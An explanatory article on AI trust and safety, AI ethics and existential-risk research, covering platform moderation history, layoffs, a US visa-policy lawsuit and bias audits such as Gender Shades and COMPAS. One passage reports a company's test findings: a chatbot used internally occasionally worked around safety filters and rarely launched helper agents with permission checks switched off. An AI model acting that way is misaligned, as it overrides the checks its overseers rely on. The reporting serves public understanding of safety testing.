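# AI trust and safety: its origins, its organisations and its disagreements with the existential-risk community

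## What trust and safety, AI ethics and existential-risk research each mean

Trust and safety is the work of protecting people from abuse and other harm on online services. The name dates from around 1999, when internet companies' main problems included fraud and spam. The makers of AI chatbots and image generators now do this work as well. Research groups outside the companies look for bias in algorithms, and campaign groups fight abusive content and harm to children. A separate community of researchers, funders and campaigners gives priority to the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control. Nearly everyone involved wants AI to be safe, but they disagree, often sharply, about which dangers that covers and which should come first.

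### Trust and safety

*Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a teaching text from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), uses "trust and safety" to mean the teams at internet companies that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences. The phrase came into use between 1999 and 2010. The auction site eBay adopted it early, using "trust" to mean users' trust in one another and in the company, and "safety" to mean keeping those users safe. The first teams fought fraud, spam and malware. Since the rise of social media, trust and safety staff have also written the rules on what a service allows and built the tools that enforce them.

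Content moderation, which means deciding what happens to material that breaks a service's rules, is only one part of trust and safety work. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety workers for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, and they stress that most people in the field are not moderators. Some work for marketplaces, dating apps or makers of location trackers, in roles ranging from engineering to law. The work requires no licence or particular degree, so Shulruff and Menking say it is arguably not yet a profession.

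According to the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), no definition of "trust and safety" suits every audience; some experts mean the company teams, while others mean the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others. *Why Engaging with Trust and Safety Matters*, from CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, lists typical tasks, including writing policy, investigating incidents, working with the police and protecting the company's brand. The last task helps explain why outsiders don't always believe the teams are on the users' side.

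The term "AI trust and safety movement" covers both this paid occupation and outside groups that often criticise the companies. No single organisation goes by the name. Accountability groups, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, investigate and campaign against biased or unaccountable algorithms. Online-harm campaign groups work against abusive content and harm to users, especially children. Many outsiders prefer other terms for their concerns. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan (2023) mention "platform accountability" and "responsible tech" in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*. They were compiling a glossary for the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry body. One outside group, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, objected that the draft definition of copyright seemed to put rightsholders before the public. The partnership adopted many of the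 clinic's changes but continued to define words as companies use them.

### AI ethics

The AI ethics community does research and advocacy on bias, lack of accountability and other social harms of AI systems in use. Bias here means a pattern in a system's behaviour that disproportionately favours or disfavours some people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the community's ideas to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the field that examines how society and technology shape each other.

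Suppose a hiring tool learns from a firm's past decisions and marks women down. An engineer may blame a badly specified objective. An AI ethicist is more likely to ask why the past decisions disadvantaged women, who chose to automate them, and who is accountable to the women denied interviews. Besides technical fixes, ethicists want affected people to have a say in the tool's design and regulators to oversee the tool.

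### Existential-risk research

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Roytburg and Miller trace the study of such risks from AI to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could turn out so well or so badly that research on aligning it with human interests has to come first. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and believes that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will kill everyone.

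In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast such worries as a set of engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Another is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Both can cause trouble without superintelligence, so an engineer can work on them without holding any view about extinction.

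Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that AI ethicists also use the word "existential" for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. This second use can mislead a newcomer.

### What each community would check in one chatbot

For example, the AI company Anthropic tested its chatbot Claude Fable 5.1 for all three kinds of concern and published the results in one document in September 2026.

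Somebody from trust and safety would start with abuse committed or suffered by a chatbot's users, such as whether it will help a man who wants to groom a child, or what it tells a user who talks about suicide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests using harmful requests in seven languages across 16 areas of the company's usage policy, its rules on what people may use the model for. The model answered harmlessly 94.67% of the time with no standing instructions and 99.53% of the time with the instructions Anthropic adds in its consumer app. Results were worse in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the model responded appropriately in 60% without instructions (with an error margin of 14 points) and 94% with the app's instructions (7 points). These tests left out the extra filters that run in the live service. Still, a trust and safety team would care about the gap,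 since other companies build products on the model without the app's instructions and write their own.

An AI-ethics researcher would ask whether the chatbot treats some groups worse than others. Anthropic tested for this with a standard set of questions, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown", and the model scored 100% on such questions. It scored 89.9% when the text did contain the answer, and was very slightly more likely to answer "unknown" when the correct answer fitted a stereotype.

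That is a good score on a narrow test. A quiz can't show whether the chatbot gives poorer medical advice to one group of users than to another. Many in AI ethics would also consider the people who were paid to rate the model's answers. Anthropic provides two sentences of policy about these workers and no figures.

Existential-risk researchers would focus on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. When used inside the company, Fable 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters, and very rarely it launched helper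 agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. They looked like attempts to finish the user's task, and Anthropic saw no sign of an independent goal.

The trust and safety and existential-risk checklists both cover weapons. Anthropic ran two kinds of tests for biological weapons. One treated them as a forbidden request, with a simulated user trying to coax help out of the model over a long conversation. The other treated them as a catastrophic risk and measured how much help the model could give at all. Trust and safety staff would call the first rule enforcement, and existential-risk researchers would call the second threat measurement, but a refusal that holds up serves both groups' aims. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the chatbot's November successor,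 Anthropic says its biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users.

The three fields also overlap on political manipulation. Anthropic had a version of the model with its refusals removed run fake-account campaigns on simulated social media, one to depress turnout for a candidate and one to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Trust and safety teams routinely deal with fake accounts, and AI ethicists study issues such as the targeting of demographic groups. But Anthropic graded the outcome on a scale of severe risks, whose upper tier is a deceptive campaign run from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were also simulated.

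Other documents also mix these concerns. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the successor's tests under headings that range from biological threats to influence campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, while its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes tests for users under 18 and for mental health alongside tests of whether the models obey restrictions.

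### Why the word "safety" causes confusion

In "trust and safety", "safety" refers to the safety of the people who use a service. "AI safety" has no settled meaning. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that many researchers would agree to a broad definition, the prevention of harm from AI systems, but often work with a narrower one, limited to catastrophic harm from future systems. Research on bias, misinformation or privacy fits the broad definition, but people in the field often treat it as marginal.

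Some engineers use "safety" to mean avoiding unintended harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, defines a safe system as one that reliably avoids harm when nobody is attacking it. Taken literally, this definition would exclude most of a trust and safety team's work, because the people the team works against intend harm. The table applies each meaning to the same cases.

| Meaning of "safety" | A scammer gets a chatbot to write fraudulent emails | A hiring tool marks women down | A future AI escapes human control |
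| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection of a service's users (trust and safety) | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Any harm from AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophes from future AI | No | No | Yes |
| Unintended harm from AI | No | Yes | Yes |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect who counts as an expert and who gets a place in political discussions. Bristow and colleagues add that using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that people who suffer discrimination from police software have no safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore recommend the broad definition, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* notes that influential documents such as the *International AI Safety Report* already often use the word this way. But under the broad definition, a government can announce money for "AI safety" without making clear which problem the money is for.

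### Longtermism, effective altruism and fear of extinction

Public argument often treats these as a single creed, but a person can hold any one of them without the others.

Longtermists believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bristow and colleagues describe the view more loosely, as the belief that a human alive in the far future should count equally with one alive today. Someone could hold that belief and still put present needs first, because they doubt that anyone can foresee what will help future people.

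Effective altruism is a community and a strand of moral philosophy concerned with doing the most good with the resources one has. A donor who concludes that mosquito nets do the most good can be an effective altruist with no interest in AI.

A person can fear extinction without holding either view. For example, a parent who expects uncontrollable AI within fifteen years is afraid for children already born. Bristow and colleagues similarly object to the label "long term", because failures to control AI may do serious damage within a decade.

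Longtermism and AI safety research are historically linked. Roytburg and Miller describe effective altruism as a heavy influence on AI safety research, one that presented reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. But this history doesn't settle whether advanced AI poses an existential risk, and refuting longtermism would not show whether people can control it.

### People who belong to more than one community

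These labels describe tendencies. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls "AI ethics" and "AI safety" fuzzy, overlapping terms. Roughly, he says, AI ethics concerns the incremental effects of present-day AI, while AI safety puts more weight on the transformative consequences of future AI. Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two opposed camps a caricature. It leaves out security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and the "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster, and it hides disagreements inside each camp.

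Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by whether they used safety terms, ethics terms or both. Only 9.5% of the papers used both. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, however, 51% had used both vocabularies, while 27% had used only safety terms and 22% only ethics terms. The method tends to overcount mixed authors, because a single stray keyword can put a specialist in that group, and sharing a vocabulary doesn't prove that researchers share priorities. Even so, the 51% figure suggests that the two fields are not entirely separate. The study provides little information about trust and safety staff, because their work mostly goes into company rules and enforcement tools rather than conference papers.

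## How online platforms built trust and safety teams and then cut them

### Volunteers, administrators and paid forum hosts

Before companies hired people to write and enforce rules, users and volunteers policed online spaces. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci (2023), in *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again*, describe how this worked on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that two graduate students at Duke University created in 1979. A reader could add someone's name to a "killfile", which hid that person's messages from that reader alone. Most administrators thought it wrong to delete a stranger's post for everybody. They held to this even when one user's program was posting about 100 messages a day denying the Armenian genocide, some of them in unrelated discussions, such as those about Thanksgiving turkey. An administrator eventually set up a filter that cancelled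 the messages, but only for users who subscribed to it.

LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world, went further towards self-government. In early 1993 its founder, Pavel Curtis, announced that he and the other administrators would stop settling users' disputes. That March a user ran code that made other people's characters perform violent and sexual acts. After a long argument on the mailing list, an administrator deleted his account. Users then built a system of petitions and mediation, and by 1996 they had approved 44 petitions for permanent changes to the world.

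Commercial services were less democratic. The owner of a dial-up bulletin board had complete control over it, though callers who disliked the owner's decisions could move to another board. The online service CompuServe hired contractors to run its forums and paid them based on how much traffic the forums drew, so outsourced moderation predates most of the web.

Usenet relied on good manners, which stopped being enough as the internet grew from about 2.6 million users in 1990 to 413 million in 2000. After one law firm posted an advertisement to 5,500 Usenet groups, some administrators gave up their principles and began blocking spammers for everyone. Zuckerman, who built the moderation department of the homepage service Tripod between 1995 and 1999, saw the development of what he and Rajendra-Nicolucci call the "customer service" model, in which paid staff decide what is acceptable and users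 have little say. They regret the change because people on all sides now regard the staff's decisions as arbitrary or corrupt, and they think users would find decisions more legitimate if users helped make them. That may be right for a community with shared interests, but their account of Usenet suggests that self-government copes badly with outsiders who only want to exploit the community.

### eBay's "well-lit marketplace"

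The auction site eBay, which began in 1995, had to persuade people to send money to strangers. Its founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted users to govern themselves by watching one another. Meg Whitman, who later ran the company, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" under central control. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, uses internal and public company documents to trace how eBay combined the two approaches under the name "trust and safety".

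Guarna argues that corporate pressures drove the change. As eBay grew from a start-up into a publicly traded multinational, its managers needed more control over what users did. Calling this control "protection" justified it morally and made it fit the early internet's talk of community. Other large platforms then adopted eBay's practices. The talk of community was prominent enough that a Purdue University researcher wrote an essay about it, *In Community We Trust*, which discussed how eBay had drawn millions of users.

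In *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a practitioners' group, attributes the field's growth mainly to increasing abuse. Email brought spam and phishing, search engines brought attempts to rig the results, and online advertising brought click fraud. Companies responded at different times and in different ways, and almost none had a dedicated team before the early 2000s.

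The two accounts are largely compatible. Fraud hurts eBay's buyers and its revenue, so a manager who fights it serves both the buyers and the company. Their interests differ when the abuse makes money for the company, or when stopping it costs more than the company would lose by letting it continue. Guarna's history helps explain why teams built around a company's needs may be weak in those cases, but it doesn't show that a self-governing eBay would have protected buyers as well.

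### What Section 230 allowed

American law allowed companies to moderate what users posted but did not require it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, generally protects an online service from liability both for what its users post and for its decisions to remove posts. If a user posts a lie about a dentist, the dentist can sue the user but usually not the website. If the website deletes the post, the user usually can't sue the website successfully either.

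A company could therefore start policing its users without becoming legally responsible for everything its staff missed, but it could also do very little policing. TSPA says the law arguably made large-scale social media possible.

American copyright law led rightsholders to send platforms takedown notices, which the platforms had to process. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected a host from liability for illegal material only if the host removed it quickly after learning of it. Companies set up many trust and safety teams partly to handle these duties, which is one reason some still work closely with legal departments.

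### How the work divides inside a company

Social media made these teams much larger. Users posted enormous amounts of public material on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and by the 2010s journalists and politicians were paying attention to what the companies removed or left up. The companies hired policy writers, moderators, speakers of more languages and specialists in particular kinds of abuse. They also developed milder measures than deletion, such as warning screens, labels and reduced visibility.

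In sextortion, for example, a criminal poses as a teenage girl, persuades a boy to send a nude picture and then threatens to share it. Policy staff decide what breaks the rules, including whether a threat counts if no picture has appeared. Engineers build a classifier, a model that sorts accounts or messages into categories, to find likely offenders. Operations staff run the queue of reports, set the targets for speed and accuracy, and handle appeals. Investigators look for connections between the accounts, perhaps a shared payment address, and may pass the evidence to the police.

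Large platforms also need people to read messages, and often give this job to outside contractors, whose moderators look at disturbing material all day. Shulruff and Menking review earlier research which found that quotas, low pay and a lack of psychological support made the harm from this work worse. Moderators who worked on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) said it helped to talk to colleagues and to keep work separate from home. They found the tools that companies offered to reduce their exposure less helpful, and felt that these tools got in the way of the job.

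### Steps towards a profession

For years companies told outsiders little about their trust and safety work. Badiei and colleagues list reasons including fear of teaching abusers how to avoid detection and concern for the privacy of the users under review. Staff also feared for their own safety, and many used pseudonyms with users because people had threatened or stalked them. The secrecy made it hard for new employees to learn from anyone outside their company. Practitioners first shared facts and figures publicly at a conference in 2018.

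The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) began in 2020 and holds an annual conference, TrustCon. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which represents companies, launched in February 2021 with a shared set of best practices. Stanford University's *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* first appeared the same year. In 2025 an international standard adopted the phrase "trust and safety", which by then was more common than alternatives such as "integrity work".

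These bodies gave the occupation a common vocabulary and places to meet, but not a shared view of its purpose. When the partnership asked for comments on its glossary, CELE, the Argentine research centre, replied that trust and safety was a way of grouping certain practices inside corporations, and doubted that its members agreed on which problems mattered. The bodies also can't protect a member who defies an employer. Trust and safety managers have no licence or enforceable code of conduct to point to, as a doctor does when refusing a hospital's instruction.

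### Whom the staff think they serve

Shulruff and Menking asked their 47 interviewees, most of them current or former managers or directors, why they did this work. The interviewees said they wanted to protect users and online spaces, enjoyed hard problems and admired their colleagues. They also described having responsibility but limited autonomy, and working for organisations that misunderstood their work. Shulruff and Menking argue that emotion is part of the expertise. Someone who can imagine how both a frightened user and an abuser will react to a new feature may spot a danger that others miss.

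An earlier study by Denyer Willis (2023) found that trust and safety practitioners focused mainly on protecting their companies. The study was based on 64 interviews and observation of a group that brought together staff from several companies.

The disagreement may partly come from who was interviewed. Shulruff and Menking recruited at professional events and through participants' contacts, and 45 of their 47 interviewees still had trust and safety or related jobs in the tech sector, so people who had left in disgust were unlikely to be in the sample. People also tend to describe themselves favourably when interviewed about their motives, and observing them at work is a partial check on that.

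Both findings could still be true of the same person. A manager might want to ban a profitable advertiser because its customers keep losing money to scams. She may care about the customers, but to win the argument she has to talk about fines, bad publicity and lost business, so an observer in the meeting would hear someone protecting the company. On this reading, limited autonomy matters more than motive, because the manager's concern for users has an effect only when she can connect it to something her superiors already want.

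*Trust and Safety: What's in a name?*, another interview study, supports that reading. It concludes that trust and safety staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to act as a bridge between platforms and the public interest. It also found that many companies were giving the work a lower priority than before.

### Layoffs and Meta's new rules

The cuts began in late 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, and dismantled much of its moderation. Large layoffs across the technology industry continued through 2023. Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 practitioners from gaming companies, marketplaces and AI platforms about this period. Shulruff and Menking summarise the results as showing that extreme content, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding together harmed practitioners' well-being. Interviewees also struggled with rules whose wording did not fit real cases, the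 speed and scale of the work, and their dependence on other teams. Layoffs would worsen most of these problems, although 20 interviews can't measure by how much.

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosened its rules on speech. Its announcement, "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", said users would instead write "Community Notes" to add context to misleading posts. The journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), says Meta also created exceptions that protected hate speech against women, immigrants and transgender people, to try to please the newly re-elected President Donald Trump.

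Meta's adoption of Community Notes and its loosening of rules on abuse deserve separate judgements. Community Notes return some decisions to users, and Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci had already named the system as a promising revival of community governance. A note can correct a false claim, but it doesn't help a woman whose abuser no longer breaks any rule.

By July 2025 Newton was reporting rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft. He also pointed to an NBC investigation that found hundreds of posts an hour on X advertising child sexual abuse material, after X stopped using an outside company's detection technology. X said it would use its own. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the change made the problem worse. Newton based his account of the wider retreat on policy changes and conversations with staff, not headcounts, so the total size of the cuts remains unclear.

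Newton criticised the field's leaders for saying nothing in public. Many of them replied, and Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) printed their objections. Some said executives had made the decisions and deserved the blame. Others feared that no other company would hire them, or that they would be harassed, as Yoel Roth was after he left his job as Twitter's head of trust and safety. Chris Roberts, a practitioner, argued that the work succeeds only behind the scenes, where staff can press for users' safety within political limits. Several had told Newton at TrustCon that their daily work had changed little, because new laws required companies to invest in child safety. He worried that this was turning the field into a compliance department.

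### The charge of censorship

Critics of moderation, among them Trump and many Republicans in Congress, say that trust and safety staff censor lawful opinion. A few companies now carry much of America's political argument, so when their staff bury a post they consider false or hateful, the critics say, a political view disappears from public debate without any vote or trial. They also believe the government was involved. In an executive order of January 2025, Trump accused the previous administration of using the fight against "misinformation" to make platforms suppress speech. Part of the argument is that several platforms banned Trump himself after his supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021.

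The critics also accuse researchers of censorship. According to the history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory on the theory that its work on disinformation was censorship. Under pressure from this inquiry and private lawsuits, the observatory lost its funding and leadership and eventually closed. Another Stanford centre now publishes the field's journal, which the observatory had published.

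Masnick (2026), in *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US*, argues that only governments, or people acting for them, can censor protected speech, and that a private website that removes a post is choosing what to associate with. This is a good argument in American constitutional law, but it doesn't resolve the worry, which someone on the left might share, that a handful of companies have so much influence over debate.

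The charge of censorship is far too broad to describe the whole occupation, though. Alice Goguen Hunsberger, who has worked in trust and safety at OpenAI and the dating app Grindr, pointed out that the field includes stopping child sexual abuse material, fraud and sextortion. Hardly anyone calls it censorship to remove an advertisement for child abuse images. The dispute is about a smaller part of the work, which deals with misinformation and hateful speech.

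### The visa policy

On 28 May 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreign nationals who were "complicit" in censoring Americans. An internal memo gave examples, such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms, or fining the platforms for refusing to censor. In July the State Department used the policy to revoke the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues and members of their families. The department described these as cases of foreign officials using government power.

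The policy widened in December, when a cable told consular officers to examine applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to search CVs, LinkedIn profiles and press appearances for work in areas including fact-checking, content moderation, compliance and trust and safety. Michigan Public's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'*, an NPR report, quotes an instruction to pursue a finding that an applicant was ineligible if there was "evidence" of complicity in censorship. Read narrowly, this would require more than a job title, but the cable did not assure applicants who had spent years catching fraudsters that officers would read it that way.

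A State Department spokesperson defended the visa policy as protection for Americans against "foreigners who wish to censor them". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *Trump's Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America's Adversaries* that the policy would make Americans less safe, because online abuse crosses borders and teams need foreign staff to deal with it. In 2018 Facebook admitted that its lack of Burmese speakers had helped spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar.

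On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, for breaking its transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he announced that he was barring five Europeans from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, had written to Musk in 2024 to warn that X faced penalties if it did not curb illegal content.
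- Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which documents hate and disinformation and presses advertisers and platforms to act.
- Clare Melford leads the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation.
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg lead HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse to get the material removed and to seek legal redress.

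Ahmed was already living in the United States as a lawful permanent resident, and Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier. Ahmed obtained a court order on 25 December that temporarily prevented his detention.

### The coalition's lawsuit

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued in March 2026. It has about 500 individual and organisational members in 47 countries, including Ahmed's and Melford's organisations. The coalition said the policy punished people for their opinions and frightened its members out of doing their work. It had suspended its in-person events in the United States. According to the court's opinion, as quoted by Masnick, one member stayed away from the coalition's 2025 summit in Berlin for fear of not getting back into the United States.

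At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the policy did not infringe free speech because it targeted people for having worked for or with foreign governments, not for what they had said (Poynter, 2026). The government also argued that courts should defer to the Secretary of State on immigration and foreign policy.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for the coalition on 14 July. He accepted that the government has a legitimate interest in protecting Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech, and he thought the Brazilian case, at least, fitted that description. Breton was a closer case, since he wrote his letter while in office. But the government had not connected any of the researchers and nonprofit leaders to any use of foreign state power. When Boasberg asked about this, the government's lawyer replied that he lacked the full records and that it would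 be unfair to judge the policy by those five people.

Boasberg gave that reply little weight, because the department had presented the five as examples and warned that it could add more. He found that the policy burdened one side of a public debate, since foreigners who campaigned for more moderation risked losing a visa or a home in the United States, while those who campaigned for less faced no comparable risk. He therefore concluded that the coalition was likely to show that the policy discriminated by viewpoint, in breach of the First Amendment.

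The District Court granted a stay under the Administrative Procedure Act, which suspends the policy itself while the case continues. An injunction would instead have ordered officials to act or refrain from acting. Because the policy itself is suspended, the stay also applies to people outside the coalition. According to the immigration law firm Fragomen, it covers all visa applicants and holders who have worked in the affected fields, but the government's separate review of applicants' social media continues. Boasberg did not decide whether the government could exclude or deport any of the five.

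The two sides then argued over how far the stay reached. The Knight First Amendment Institute, one of the coalition's legal representatives, keeps a docket on its *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page. According to that docket, the court partly granted the coalition's request for clarification on 1 October and confirmed on 4 November that a disputed "paragraph 8" falls within the stay. The docket lists no final judgment on whether the policy is lawful.

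### Nearly 1,400 people in San Francisco

TrustCon drew nearly 1,400 people the week after the July ruling, according to *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (Magid, 2026). That turnout makes it hard to claim that the occupation has collapsed, but it is a poor guide to how many people the large platforms still employ, since conferences also attract job-seekers and vendors. One speaker, the marketing chief of the risk-management company Socure, presented research in which 97% of business leaders reported at least one growth benefit from spending on trust and safety. The argument that such spending helps a business grow would have been familiar at eBay, though he had an obvious interest in the result.

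Many of the conference's attendees now work on AI products. Del Harvey, who built Twitter's trust and safety organisation and now chairs TSPA, argued there that AI safety is the next stage of trust and safety rather than a new discipline. She appeared on stage with David Orr, head of Safeguards at Anthropic, whose concerns included people using a chatbot to help make biological weapons.

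## How researchers exposed algorithmic bias and founded accountability groups

Trust and safety teams mostly look for people who abuse a product. In the mid-2010s, academics and journalists began to check whether the product itself treated some people worse than others. Their main tool was the algorithmic audit, a structured test of whether a system works less well for some groups or treats them unfairly. An auditor chooses the groups, builds a test set with known correct answers, runs the system on it and compares the error rates. Publishing the results puts pressure on the company, and a second test some months later shows whether anything changed.

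An auditor needs only a way to give a system inputs and record its outputs, so a graduate student could audit a Microsoft system without the company's code or cooperation.

### Gender Shades

As a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joy Buolamwini noticed that some face-detection programs worked less well on Black people than on white people. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had studied at Stanford, began advising Buolamwini on publishing her results (Simonite 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled people in photographs as male or female based on their faces.

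They compared people by skin type rather than race, because people within one racial category vary widely in appearance and the categories differ between countries. They used a six-point scale from dermatology, and called the first three types "lighter" and the last three "darker". They then split each half by gender, which gave four groups.

Existing test sets were of little use for this. In one that the US government had released as geographically diverse, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The labellers relied on names, titles and appearance to determine gender.

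The table gives the share of each group that each product mislabelled in 2017.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products were right 88% to 94% of the time overall, and a company that published only its overall accuracy could have made its product seem to work well for everyone. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but at least 61% of each product's errors.

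Photo quality is unlikely to explain the gap, although the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African pictures, which were good and showed the widest range of skin colours. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors, and Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the products might have learned from too few faces with certain shapes or styles of presenting gender.

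The study tested only how well software guesses gender, so the error rates in the table don't apply to the face recognition police use to match a face to a name. The audit also had to use the companies' two gender labels, which leave out many transgender people.

### Whether the companies improved

The companies received the results, without company names, in December 2017, about two months before the public did. IBM said it released a new version 66 days later, while Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

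Buolamwini and Raji also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and one from Kairos, a smaller company, mislabelled 22.5%. This suggests that public naming works, though nobody had tested those two companies' products in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which strengthens the case that naming had an effect.

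A company can also make its progress look larger than it is. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score above 99%, which leaves out many of the hard cases. Companies may also have tuned their products to photographs like those in the audit. A later US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

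To reduce the error rates, IBM built a data set of more varied faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to take part in face recognition research. Some critics also did not want police to have more accurate face recognition. After the racial justice protests of June 2020, IBM left the face recognition business, Amazon paused sales to police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. *Gender Shades* had helped the campaigners who wanted these changes, but the companies' decisions can't be attributed to the paper alone because they followed the protests.

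### COMPAS and the meanings of "fair"

Fairness was relatively easy to define in *Gender Shades*, because every label was either right or wrong and a perfect product would have made no errors for anyone. It is much harder to define for a system that predicts what people will do.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida mainly used the scores to help decide whether to release people before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction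 of higher risk. The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score, and the tool more often underestimated the risk of white defendants. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that this was the wrong comparison. Its *Response to ProPublica* says the reporters' statistics ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffended. The company considers a score fair if it means the same thing for everyone, and the third row shows that a higher-risk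 score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool could satisfy both in this situation. Her proof rests on one equation, which holds for any group of people:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
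- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rated high risk.

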